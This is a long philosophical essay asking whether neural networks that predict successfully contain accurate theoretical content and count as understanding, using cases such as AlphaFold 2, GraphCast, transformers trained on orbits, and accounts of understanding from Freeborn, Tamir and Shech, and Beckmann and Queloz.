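Chess differs most from physics in whether its concepts go beyond the inputs. A planet's position and velocity at one moment don't determine its mass, so the mass is a further fact about the planet. In chess, the board and the rules already determine which side can force a win. A concept such as "the initiative" adds no hidden fact about the position, but sums up the consequences of more continuations than anybody could work through. Chess concepts count as theoretical if a posit only has to organize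 facts that would otherwise seem unrelated and extend to new ones, but not if it has to name something hidden.

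## Whether predictive success shows that hidden content is accurate

Premise 5 of the argument requires a network's theoretical content to be accurate enough. Researchers can sometimes check this directly, as Lemos and colleagues did when they compared the masses their network had learned with the known masses of the planets. But scientists most want help with systems that nobody understands yet, where they have the network's record of predictions but nothing to compare its hidden content with. Philosophers have long argued about whether a theory's successful predictions show that it is true, and some now apply one of the arguments from that debate to networks.

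### The no miracles argument

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. Chemists use the theory of molecules to predict how new substances will behave, for example, and it would be an astonishing coincidence if these predictions kept coming true even though nothing like molecules existed. People who accept this "no miracles argument" are usually scientific realists, who think successful theories are roughly right about things nobody can observe. Anti-realists think success is a reason to trust a theory's predictions but not its account of hidden things.

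Bas van Fraassen argued instead that the success of scientific theories is unsurprising because scientists throw away the ones that fail. Jarrett Leplin replied that tough competition for places explains why Wimbledon finalists in general are great players, but not why a particular finalist is great, which depends on things like technique and fitness. Similarly, training explains how engineers came to have a network that predicts well, but we can still ask what about the trained network makes its predictions correct.

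The simplest version of the argument concerns a single theory. Success is likely if the theory is approximately true and unlikely if it isn't, so a successful theory is probably approximately true. This reasoning commits the base-rate fallacy. Suppose a medical test gives a positive result for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. If ten people in 10,000 have the disease, nine of them will test positive, along with 999 healthy people, so fewer than 1% of the people who test positive are ill. Likewise, nobody can work out how likely a successful theory is to be true without knowing how common true theories are. Realists could assume that true theories are common enough, but anti-realists don't accept this.

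Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann suggested a way round the problem in 2018. Scientists can't observe how many theories in a field are true, but they can observe how many succeed. Every success comes from either a true theory or a false one, so:

success rate = a × t + b × (1 − t)

Here t is the share of theories that are approximately true, a is the probability that a true theory succeeds, and b is the probability that a false one does. Solving for t gives:

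t = (success rate − b) / (a − b)

By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a successful theory is true is then a × t divided by the success rate.

Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel, who adapted the argument to AI in 2024, illustrate these equations with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and a success rate of 0.3. The share of true theories is then (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is true is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75. The argument can therefore work even if most theories are unsuccessful. But the result depends heavily on b. The table shows what happens to 1,000 theories if b is 0.25 instead.

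| | b = 0.1 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| True theories | 250 | 77 |
| True theories that succeed | 225 | 69 |
| False theories that succeed | 75 | 231 |
| Share of successful theories that are true | 75% | 23% |

Both columns contain 300 successful theories, so we can't determine which column describes our situation by counting successes. If b were 0.3, the equations would imply that no theories are true. The argument therefore requires independent evidence that false theories rarely succeed.

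### The version for AI systems

Rowbottom and colleagues replace theories with the predictive AI systems that scientists use. Given how often such systems succeed, they argue:

- A system that accurately represents the target of its task is likely to succeed.
- A system that does not is unlikely to succeed.
- A successful system therefore probably represents its target accurately.

They claim only that this argument is as good as the traditional one, not that it is sound, so an anti-realist could agree with them and still reject both arguments. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, suggested that machine learning might lead to the triumph of anti-realism, because its tools predict successfully without any account of what exists.

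The AI version refers to accuracy instead of truth because a network contains no sentences, and something that isn't a sentence, such as a map, can still be accurate. The argument also works only if networks can represent things without anyone intending them to, which depends on the theories of content discussed earlier.

A further difficulty is that networks don't contain anything easily recognizable as a theory. Rowbottom and colleagues reply that theories never make predictions on their own. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier worked out where to look for Neptune using Newton's law of gravitation, observations of Uranus, an idealized model of the solar system, mathematical approximations and the Titius–Bode law, a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets. Astronomers found Neptune even though the Titius–Bode law is far from true. This success supports the accuracy of Le Verrier's assumptions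 as a whole, but not of each one.

This makes the argument more plausible but less useful for premise 5, which concerns particular hidden states. A network could contain an equivalent of the Titius–Bode law, a variable that works well enough in combination with others but corresponds to nothing real. Even if the argument is sound, researchers can't use it to identify which of a successful network's variables correspond to something real.

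It is also unclear which systems to count. Scientists mostly use networks that did well in tests, and they rarely publish the ones they abandoned. Nearly every system in use is therefore successful, whether or not it is accurate, and b is high among these systems. An informative success rate would have to include the discarded networks. The argument in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* has a more basic problem. It is open to the base-rate objection because it relies on how well networks generalize without estimating how common accurate ones are.

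### AlphaFold 2

Rowbottom and colleagues illustrate the argument with AlphaFold 2. In CASP14, a competition that compares predicted protein shapes with experimental ones, AlphaFold 2's typical error for a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The runner-up's typical error was 2.8 ångströms.

AlphaFold 2 works in two stages. The first, called the Evoformer, compares the protein's amino acid sequence with those of related proteins and uses known structures as templates. Related proteins help because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. If a mutation makes one larger, a mutation that makes its neighbour smaller may keep the protein stable. The Evoformer produces two tables of numbers, one with information about the sequence's evolutionary relatives and one about how pairs of amino acids are likely to be arranged in space. The second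 stage turns these tables into atom positions, which it then refines.

It is hard to see how AlphaFold 2 could do so well if it systematically misrepresented protein shapes, for example by violating basic geometry. But its output is a shape, so accuracy about shapes is nearly the same as success. The Evoformer's table of pairs is a more interesting example because it is an intermediate step. Rowbottom and colleagues point out that a scientist could use the Evoformer's results to narrow down a protein's possible structures, and that systematic errors in them would damage the final prediction.

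AlphaFold 2's predictive success is much weaker evidence that its hidden content is accurate about why proteins fold as they do. A network could learn from evolutionary patterns which amino acids end up close together without representing the forces between them. Rowbottom and colleagues think that AlphaFold 2 may contain many statistical laws relating the parts of a structure, but they accept that no one can know because the network is opaque.

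They add that the explanation of AlphaFold 2's success does not depend on its history. If it had popped into existence fully formed on a server, it would predict just as well, and for the same reason. This seems right about the predictions, but it conflicts with one of the theories of content they rely on. On a classical teleofunctional theory, a network with no history of design or training would resemble Swampman: its states would not be about anything, so accurate representation could not explain its success.

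### Quasi-representations and GraphCast

One solution is to drop aboutness from the argument. In a talk described in AI-Humanity's *What’s hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, the speaker raised two doubts about whether the earlier AI version of the argument was as plausible as the traditional one, and introduced quasi-representations in response. *Explaining AI’s successes* develops the idea. The new argument concludes only that successful networks contain quasi-representations, whether or not these are about anything.

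The paper's example is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's network for global weather forecasting. GraphCast takes two recent states of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later and repeats this to forecast up to ten days ahead. Suppose one pattern in its hidden layers changes with a hurricane's position and another with the hurricane's strength. These patterns could help explain a good forecast whether or not they are about the hurricane. The same explanation would apply to an identical network that had appeared from nowhere, without being trained.

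The new argument is more plausible because its conclusion is weaker, and *Explaining AI’s successes* presents it as compatible with some forms of anti-realism. But it supports premise 5 only conditionally. A state that isn't about anything is neither accurate nor inaccurate. It only has a structure that would make it accurate if it were about the right thing, and something else has to make it about that thing.

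The paper also defends the argument against the charge of triviality. A coffee stain that happens to be shaped like Iceland would be a good map of Iceland if it were about Iceland. If that is enough to make the stain a quasi-representation, then quasi-representations are everywhere, and finding one in GraphCast is insignificant. The paper mainly claims that the new argument has whatever force no-miracles reasoning has for ordinary theories. This answers someone who accepts that reasoning for ordinary theories but doubts that it extends to AI, though it doesn't by itself distinguish GraphCast's hidden layers from the coffee stain.

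One way to distinguish them is to require the match to explain the success. A coffee stain may match the shape of Iceland, but nobody finds their way around the island because of it. If researchers shifted the network's internal pattern for the hurricane's position and the forecast hurricane moved accordingly, the match would help explain the forecast's success. This requirement keeps the claim from being trivial, but it also means that researchers have to intervene inside the network to establish it, since a good forecast isn't enough.

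### How networks succeed by shortcuts

The AI version still needs evidence that inaccurate systems rarely succeed. The main reason to doubt that claim is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the available data but has no stable connection to it. In the wolf example, a network that relied only on snow would classify 96 of the 100 photographs correctly. It would probably do about as well on new photographs from the same collection, which would have the same backgrounds, but it would fail on photographs of wolves on grass.

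Engineers usually draw their test data from the same source as their training data, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. Success on a harder test can be good evidence of accuracy even when success on an ordinary test isn't. Suppose that 77 of 1,000 networks are accurate, as in the second column of the table above, and that the harder test passes 80% of the accurate networks but only 2% of the others. About 62 accurate networks and 18 inaccurate ones would pass, so the share of successful networks that are accurate would rise from 23% to about 77%.

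Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, ran a modest test of this kind. They trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using small tissue images from one Dutch hospital, and then tested it on images from another hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. The probability that the network scored a random cancerous image higher than a random healthy one was 0.98 for unseen slides from the first hospital and 0.94 for slides from the second, where guessing would give 0.5. The network had apparently learned mostly features that the two hospitals' images share, although these might not be the features a pathologist would use.

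### How new the test cases are

Pizzochero and Ratti nevertheless doubt that such results count as predictions in the sense that matters to philosophers. A theory *accommodates* a fact if someone constructed it to fit that fact, and *predicts* a fact if it fits without having been constructed to do so. Many philosophers think that predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodations do, because an author can easily adjust a false theory to fit known facts. Rowbottom and colleagues likewise consider only cases with many successful novel predictions.

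Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training selects a network to fit patterns rather than individual images. A new image from the first hospital contains the same patterns as the training images, so they count a correct answer about it as an accommodation. An image from the second hospital shares only some of the patterns, which makes it a mixed case. A correct answer about an image that shared none of them would be luck.

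They measure where a case falls between these extremes by calculating how far its hidden representation is from those of the nearest training examples, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible). For the second hospital, the median distance to the ten nearest training images was 0.11 when the network was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. The network also tended to be less confident in its correct answers when the images were farther from the training images.

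Pizzochero and Ratti then tested ESM-2, a protein language model with 650 million parameters. They took 300 proteins that entered a database in 2026, at least five years after the network's training data, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. ESM-2 filled in 5,583 of these correctly. The median distance for the correct answers was 0.17, again measured using the ten nearest neighbours, which came from a sample of 10,000 older proteins. They conclude that even a large network in scientific use mostly accommodates.

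The hospital results are a useful warning that predictive success is least reliable where cases are least familiar. The distances are weaker evidence about accommodation because they come from the network's own latent space. A network that had learned to recognize cancer and ignore the staining would place images from both hospitals close together, so an accurate representation would also produce a small distance. The proteins' distance of 0.17 is hard to interpret without a comparison, since random strings of amino acids might not be much farther away.

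Pizzochero and Ratti's comparison with general relativity is more persuasive. Einstein chose the theory partly because of principles, such as the equivalence principle, that did not come from the data it was later tested on. These principles helped determine its prediction about starlight bending near the Sun. Most networks have only very general constraints apart from their training data. A new kind of question about the same target system would therefore test a network more rigorously than another example of a familiar question would.

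### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict the paths of planets also learns Newtonian mechanics, which would allow it to answer other questions about the same planets.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets. They divided each axis of space into 7,000 intervals, so that a planet's position became a pair of symbols, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next symbols. On solar systems the network had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean that they accounted for all the variation in the planets' positions. One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 1/6,000 that of a baseline that repeated the planet's last position.

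Vafa and colleagues then examined the network's inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner tends to adopt when many rules fit the few examples it has seen. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on its state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. A network that has learned this should tend to treat planets in similar states alike, even in a new task.

To test this, they invented 100 small tasks in which the correct answer was a simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on 100 examples of each task and compared the copies' answers for new orbits. They also trained an "oracle", a simple program that received the true state directly. If the network generalized by state, it would give similar answers for pairs of orbits that the oracle treated alike. Instead, the network often gave similar answers for very different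 states and different answers for very similar ones.

They also asked the network for the gravitational force on each planet. For our own solar system, they trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits and asked for the rest. Its answers were poor, although an oracle with the same number of examples did well. For the size of the force, they used thousands of simulated systems and then applied symbolic regression to the network's answers. They repeated this with five samples of systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was:

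F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

Here m₁ is the mass of one of the two bodies. Distance doesn't appear in this formula or in two of the others. The same method recovered Newton's law from the oracle's answers for all five samples.

A smaller test of three general-purpose language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also gave mostly poor results. Each model received a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without being told that these values were forces, and had to fill in the missing ones. Those models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

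### What the failure does and does not establish

The formulas may be misleading. When answers contain large errors, symbolic regression can fit the errors, and it then produces a different odd formula for each sample. The five formulas therefore show that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that it contained five laws of its own. Vafa and colleagues claim only that the network behaves *as if* it constructs different laws.

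A more serious objection is that the network may have lacked the necessary information. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, but the force on it is proportional to its mass. The oracle received the masses, but the network received only positions. Some features of the study reduce this worry. In the test on our solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the effect of mass. In the test on simulated systems, the network received two true force values from each system it had to extrapolate to. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where both move noticeably, and the resulting formula was still wrong.

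It is also possible that the network contained the relevant quantities but the extra training did not use them. Vafa and colleagues deliberately tested how the network learns rather than what its hidden layers encode. Their test is therefore a good way to assess whether the content carries over to new problems, but it is less decisive about whether the content exists.

Their Othello networks predicted legal moves almost perfectly but did not generalize from one board to another as they should if they relied on the board to learn new tasks. When the team trained some of them to output the board, the result was often wrong in places but still had the same legal moves as the real board. Still, a transformer first trained on Othello judged which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Most plausibly, the networks had learned a good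 deal about the board, and had learned it best where it affected which moves were legal.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network's design had made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to learn. The design divides each axis of space into 7,000 intervals and treats them as unrelated symbols. Before training, the network has no information that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501 and far from interval 1. It has to learn this from the data, and it needs a good map of space to work out distances, let alone forces.

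Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for such a map in the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released. They recovered each coordinate with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit passed through this map came out as four fuzzy clouds. In a simpler task, using fewer intervals gave a much better map. When the number of intervals doubled, keeping the map equally good took slightly more than twice as much data.

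They therefore trained new networks on ordinary coordinates. When a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors accumulated, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the networks to tolerate such errors. With suitable noise, these networks predicted orbits better than networks that used intervals.

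However, a network that could see 100 earlier positions still had only a rough representation of the force. Liu and colleagues then restricted what the networks could see. Over a short time Δt, physics gives approximately:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The current position determines the acceleration, so two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network computes something equivalent to the force. The table shows how well linear probes recovered the force and the shape of the orbit.

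| Positions the network could see | Force (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) | Long predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |

Networks given a long history of positions represented the size and shape of the whole ellipse, as Kepler did, while networks given only two positions represented the force, as Newton did. The designers supplied the idea that only the most recent positions matter, which is a large part of the difference between Newton's approach and Kepler's, but they did not supply the law of gravitation.

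This reply shows that Vafa and colleagues' negative result doesn't apply to transformers in general. It doesn't directly rebut that result, because Liu and colleagues used probes and did not repeat the test of adapting a network to new tasks. Their simulated planets also all orbited the same fixed sun, so the networks were not tested on different masses. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's kind of representation would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

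The last column of the table is a serious problem for using predictive success as evidence of theoretical content. The networks that represented the force best made worse long-range predictions than those that fit a whole ellipse, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. Choosing the most successful network would therefore have meant choosing one that represented the force less accurately.

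The Keplerian networks were accurate about the geometry of orbits, though less accurate about what causes it. Planets do move on near-perfect ellipses, and the size of an ellipse determines how long the orbit takes. The networks are therefore not examples of success without accuracy, and Liu and colleagues seem too harsh in describing them as fitting curves and effectively memorizing the training distribution.

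Whether inaccurate systems often succeed thus depends on what "accurate" covers. If it covers only the positions of planets, a network that gets them wrong can't succeed, so the second premise of the AI version is almost trivially true. The premise is much less secure if gravity is included, because a network can predict orbits extremely well while representing the force poorly. The more theoretical the content, the less a good prediction supports it, unless the network could not do the task without that content.

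### What weather networks encode

Weather forecasting is a harder test of this conclusion, because a network can't predict the weather by fitting a simple curve such as an ellipse. GraphCast and similar networks match or beat traditional forecasts calculated from the equations of physics. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) adapted methods for interpreting language models to GraphCast's intermediate layers and found features with a recognizable physical meaning. These features are more direct evidence that GraphCast contains quasi-representations than its good forecasts are.

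Researchers at LMU Munich are examining how GraphCast builds a forecast. They feed the hidden representation from an intermediate layer straight into the decoder, the part of the network that normally turns the final layer into a weather map. The result should show what the forecast would be if the calculation stopped there. But the decoder was trained only on the final layer, and hidden representations change form from layer to layer. A strange intermediate map might therefore reflect a poor match between the decoder and that layer rather than bad physics in the layer.

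Another approach is to compare errors. Craig reports in *The physics of AI weather models* that AI systems' errors in five-day forecasts of atmospheric pressure patterns resemble each other more than they resemble the errors of physics-based models. This suggests that the AI systems may share a description of the atmosphere that differs from the one in physics-based models. However, networks trained on similar weather records could make similar errors for that reason alone, so shared errors do not show that the shared description is accurate.

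Forecasts can also be good when some of the physics is missing. GenCast, another Google DeepMind system, produces a set of possible forecasts to show how uncertain the weather is. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow into large differences (the butterfly effect). *Good Forecast, Missing Physics*, published on Research Communities by Springer Nature, describes a study that tested whether the differences between GenCast's forecasts have this physical basis. Jin-Ho Yoon, a co-author of the study, concluded that statistical properties limit the variety of the forecasts and that physical law does not underlie it. The problem is worst at the smallest scales, where the amount of variation can look right even though the physics behind it is wrong.

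## Accounts of understanding that a network could satisfy

The last premise of the argument is that having and using accurate theoretical content is enough for some kind of understanding. Whether this is true depends on what understanding is. Philosophers, who wrote most of their accounts with human scientists in mind, disagree about whether it is an ability, a representation with the right structure, or the grasp of an explanation. *Pragmatic Understanding and AI* similarly distinguishes pragmatic understanding (being able to do something), objectual understanding (grasping enough of the relations that unify a domain) and explanatory understanding.

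### Two drivers

Suppose two people drive taxis in the same city. One has memorized directions between every pair of the city's 50 landmarks, 2,450 lists in all, and the other has learned a map. On an ordinary day they take the same routes. When roadworks close a street, the driver with the lists is stuck on every trip that uses it, while the driver with the map finds another route.

Accounts based on ability focus on how the driver copes with the roadworks. Alison Hills holds that people who understand why something is so can draw the right conclusion in a similar but new case, whereas people can know a fact without being able to do this. Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences without exact calculation, much as the driver with the map can see at a glance that closing the bridge would cut the city in half.

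In 2013 Daniel Wilkenfeld proposed that to understand something is to have a mental representation of it that one could modify in small ways to make useful inferences. In 2019 he proposed instead that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information from an accurate but smaller representation. His example is a proof in logic of 20 or 30 steps. Students who have memorized the steps can't complete the proof if they forget one, but he remembers a few basic facts and rules and can rebuild the proof from them. On this account, the driver with the map understands the city better even if no street ever closes.

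Michael Strevens holds that understanding a phenomenon means grasping a correct explanation of it, and Kareem Khalifa also ties understanding closely to explanation. On these accounts, having a good map is not enough for understanding. For example, traffic may build up at a bridge every evening because it is the only way across the river. A map shows that there is only one bridge, but someone could navigate with it for years without connecting that fact to the traffic jams.

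A network can more easily satisfy accounts of understanding that require an ability or a representation than accounts that require grasping an explanation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a framework by H. Chen and colleagues on which the same machine can count as understanding under ability-based accounts, because it does well on benchmarks, but not under accounts based on internal models. Networks probably can't grasp an explanation if grasping involves consciously accepting it. If grasping means using the dependencies that the explanation describes, the solar system network of Lemos and colleagues is a plausible candidate, since it used its learned masses to calculate how strongly each body pulls on the others.

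### Three indicators in deep learning

In 2023, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech drew three indicators of understanding from these accounts and looked for their counterparts in neural networks. They present the indicators as evidence of understanding, but take no position on whether any is necessary or all three together are sufficient. They don't claim that any existing network understands anything.

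One indicator of understanding is reliable and robust performance. A child who reliably recognizes cats can identify cats they have never seen before. If the ability is also robust, it extends to related tasks, such as recognizing cartoon cats. For a network, reliability corresponds to low error on test data from the same source as the training data, and robustness corresponds to how little further training the network needs for a related task. The orbit network that Vafa and colleagues studied was very reliable at predicting positions but not at all robust when the task changed to predicting forces.

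Another indicator is that the hidden representation contains the information relevant to the task and nothing else. Tamir and Shech make this precise with the information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied to deep networks in 2015. Let x be the input, h the hidden representation and y the correct answer. The mutual information I(x; h) measures, in bits, how much h reveals about the input. The conditional entropy H(y | h) measures how much uncertainty about the answer remains for someone who knows h. A good representation makes the following sum small:

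H(y | h) + β × I(x; h)

The first term penalizes missing information and the second penalizes unnecessary information. β sets the weight of the second penalty. The table applies the formula to the XOR task with β = 0.1 and all four inputs equally likely.

| What the hidden layer stores | I(x; h) | H(y \| h) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs | 2 bits | 0 | 0.2 |
| The number of inputs that are on | 1.5 bits | 0 | 0.15 |
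| Only the answer | 1 bit | 0 | 0.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 bit | 1 |

The XOR network's hidden layer corresponds to the second row. It does better than a copy of the inputs because it doesn't record which input was on. If the penalty weight β were above 1, storing nothing would give the lowest sum.

In photographs, much of the irrelevant information is about things like lighting and camera angle. Alessandro Achille and Stefano Soatto reported in 2018 that when they put more weight on the second penalty, hidden layers carried less information about obstructions they had added to the pictures.

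The remaining indicator is a well-structured representation, such as the map. Tamir and Shech look for two signs of it in networks. The first is that hidden representations of similar cases lie close together. The second is that the representation is disentangled, with separate directions for factors such as a chair's size and the style of its legs.

Tamir and Shech use the example of a gate that should open only for cats to illustrate how the indicators support comparisons. A heat sensor set to the warmth of a cat would also open the gate for a small dog. A trained network might keep it closed, and researchers could examine which differences between cats and dogs its hidden layers preserve. Tamir and Shech conclude that the network is closer than the sensor to a human gatekeeper's understanding. This seems a sensible use of the indicators, because it doesn't require deciding where understanding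 begins.

### Problems with measuring information and structure

Under the information bottleneck, the best possible representation for a single task is the answer alone, as the table shows. A network that had memorized the four answers could store only the answer, and would score better than one that counted the inputs. Minimizing information for one task also removes information that other tasks might need, whereas a scientific posit such as mass is valuable because it helps with many tasks.

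Mutual information also does not depend on how the information is arranged. Any invertible scrambling of h leaves both terms of the formula unchanged, so an encrypted map would score the same as a legible one. Networks also may not need to discard information to generalize. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues found that ReLU networks could generalize without the compression that earlier experiments had observed in networks with a different activation function.

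A measure of disentanglement is meant to detect arrangement, but Locatello and colleagues showed that unlabelled data do not determine which factors a network should separate. The two indicators that concern a network's internals are therefore most useful when researchers already know the target system well. For an unfamiliar system, robust performance on new tasks is the easiest of the three indicators to check.

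### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn goes further and proposes conditions for what he calls systematic understanding. A system understands a certain property of its target insofar as:

- it contains a part that works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target
- this model tracks the property without memorizing it
- bridge principles connect the model to the target
- the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

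"Adequate" means good enough for the system's purposes, so the model may idealize or even misrepresent some things. Understanding comes in degrees. Freeborn holds that Tycho Brahe understood a little about planetary orbits because his tables allowed short-term predictions, Kepler understood more because he could derive the positions from an ellipse, and Newton understood still more because he could derive the ellipse from a force.

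To define memorization, Freeborn uses the idea that a pattern in data makes a shorter description possible. Let L(D) be the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) the number needed to state a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number needed to fill in whatever the hypothesis leaves out or gets wrong. The hypothesis captures a pattern only if:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Suppose the data record whether each year from 1 to 10,000 is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar. A plain list takes one bit per year, or 10,000 bits. The rule "every fourth year" might take 100 bits to write as a program. It is wrong about 75 years, such as 1900, and naming each one takes 14 bits, so the total is 100 + 75 × 14 = 1,150 bits. The full rule might take 200 bits and is right about every year. Both rules satisfy the inequality, but a program that just stores the list does not.

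Freeborn considers compression necessary but not sufficient, because shortcuts compress data too. In the wolf and dog example, the rule "wolf if there is snow" has few exceptions, so it would shorten the list of labels. He therefore suggests also testing whether the system's answer stays roughly the same when researchers change things that make no difference to the property, such as the background of a photograph. Someone has to decide which changes make no difference, and Freeborn accepts that this depends on one's interests.

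He also counts a bridge principle as part of the system only if the designers fix it before use, it runs automatically and it contributes to the system's normal outputs. Researchers' later analyses, such as training a probe, can provide evidence about the model but do not count as the system's own derivation. Without these limits, an ingenious observer could credit almost any system with understanding by doing the difficult part of the derivation themselves.

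### Counting the holes in a torus

Freeborn's simplest example tests these limits. A torus is the surface of a ring doughnut. Its designer can describe it with a function that is zero on the surface, negative inside the dough and positive everywhere else:

F(x, y, z) = (R − √(x² + y²))² + z² − r²

Here R = 2 is the distance from the centre of the hole to the middle of the dough, and r = 0.7 is the radius of the dough. At the centre of the hole, F = 2² − 0.7² = 3.51. Freeborn trained a small network to predict F from the three coordinates, using 262,144 points on a grid. He was interested in the number of holes, but gave the network no information about it.

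The network outputs one number for one point, so something else has to count the holes. Freeborn used a standard program, called marching cubes, to build a surface out of triangles wherever the network's output crosses zero. He then calculated the surface's Euler characteristic, which is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. For a closed surface in one piece:

holes = (2 − Euler characteristic) / 2

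A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces. Corners minus edges plus faces equals 2, which means the cube has no holes. The same calculation for the network's surface gave 0, which means one hole, the correct number. Freeborn concludes that the network has a structural understanding of this property.

The network passes the compression test. Its 4,481 parameters take about 143,000 bits at ordinary computer precision, while the training values take about 8.4 million. Even if correcting the network's errors took half as many bits as the training values, the total would still be much smaller than 8.4 million bits.

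The fourth condition, derivation, is harder to assess because Freeborn describes the counting step in two ways. The main text and one footnote treat the extraction and counting programs as part of the system, but another footnote calls marching cubes a tool the human investigator uses to inspect what the network has learned.

If the programs belong to the investigator, the network does not derive the number of holes, so by Freeborn's rule it does not fully satisfy his conditions for this property. Instead, the investigator learns something from the network. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that such learning depends on the evidence linking the model to its target, not on the model's simplicity.

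If the programs belong to the system, the system satisfies the condition, but less of the success is due to the network. The same programs would count the holes in any surface. They would almost certainly find one hole if given the raw training values instead of the network's predictions, since the grid points are about 0.11 apart and the dough is 1.4 thick. A stored list of those values plus the programs would therefore also give the right answer. Freeborn requires added routines to be integrated with the learned part well enough to form a single competence, and these programs look more like an attachment.

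It seems best to say that the network learned the shape and the attached programs counted its holes. We can attribute to the network some understanding of which points lie inside the solid torus, because the sign of its output indicates whether a point is inside. It has no information about why there is a hole. The hole would close if R shrank to 0.5 while r stayed at 0.7, but the network learned only one torus and R was not among its inputs. The network would therefore not count as understanding the hole under an account based on explanation.

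### Three tiers and their internal evidence

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz start from the idea that to understand is to grasp connections, and distinguish three tiers of understanding by what the model connects.

| Tier | What the model has | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature for the many ways in which a thing can appear | The feature responds to varied descriptions, responds most strongly only to that thing, and affects the output |
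| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, including facts that change | Interventions show where the model recalls a fact, or edit its record of the current situation |
| Principled | A compact circuit that gives the right answers for a whole class of problems | Researchers work out the circuit's steps, test it on new cases, and disable either the circuit or everything else |

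The main example of conceptual understanding is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Other bridges and landmarks in San Francisco activated it only weakly. When the researchers fixed the feature's activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

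Setting a feature to ten times its normal maximum activation shows what the feature can do to the output. This is much better evidence than a list of texts that activate the feature, because Heap and colleagues found easily described features in untrained networks too. But activations that high never occur in ordinary use, so smaller changes would be better evidence of what the feature normally does.

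For facts that stay the same, Beckmann and Queloz's evidence is a link from the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to one for San Francisco. For facts that change, they rely on Othello-GPT's record of the board.

The principled tier requires more than a general procedure. Many language models contain an "induction head", a circuit that completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit makes "Jordan" more likely after the next "Michael". It also completes repeated random strings, so it isn't a store of common phrases. Beckmann and Queloz still place it below the principled tier because it doesn't connect any facts.

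Beckmann and Queloz's example of principled understanding is a small network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It converts each number into a rotation around a circle with 113 steps and combines the rotations. For 55 + 71 = 126, the combined rotation goes once around the circle and stops at step 13, which is the remainder. They argue that the circuit functionally meets the main conditions for explanatory understanding, because it relies on true geometrical relations, unifies many separate sums and gives correct answers to new ones.

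A pocket calculator poses a problem for this argument, because it too contains a compact circuit that gives correct answers to new sums. It also seems to satisfy Freeborn's four conditions. Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as discovering its algorithm, which would exclude the calculator, but where a procedure came from makes no difference to what a system can do with it. It is more convincing to accept that the calculator has a minimal kind of understanding, but one of little significance. Freeborn calls his account deliberately thin and says that it does not analyse the ordinary concept of understanding. But if simple devices can satisfy an account, it is less significant that a network satisfies it.

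A good circuit may also not be enough. Beckmann and Queloz describe research on language models that contain a circuit for judging whether an argument is logically valid. Other mechanisms respond to whether the argument's statements are plausible, and these can override the circuit, so that a model rejects a valid argument because its premises are absurd. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, therefore also require that the model use its sound circuitry reliably in the right cases and that this circuitry control the output. These additions bring their account closer to premise 2 of the argument, which also requires that a network's output depend on its internal variables.

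### Understanding as performance in an exam

Teachers judge whether students understand physics by setting them problems, without examining their brains. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) argue that people should judge machines the same way. They see no reason why only one kind of mechanism could produce understanding, and consider it unhelpful to require certain internal representations.

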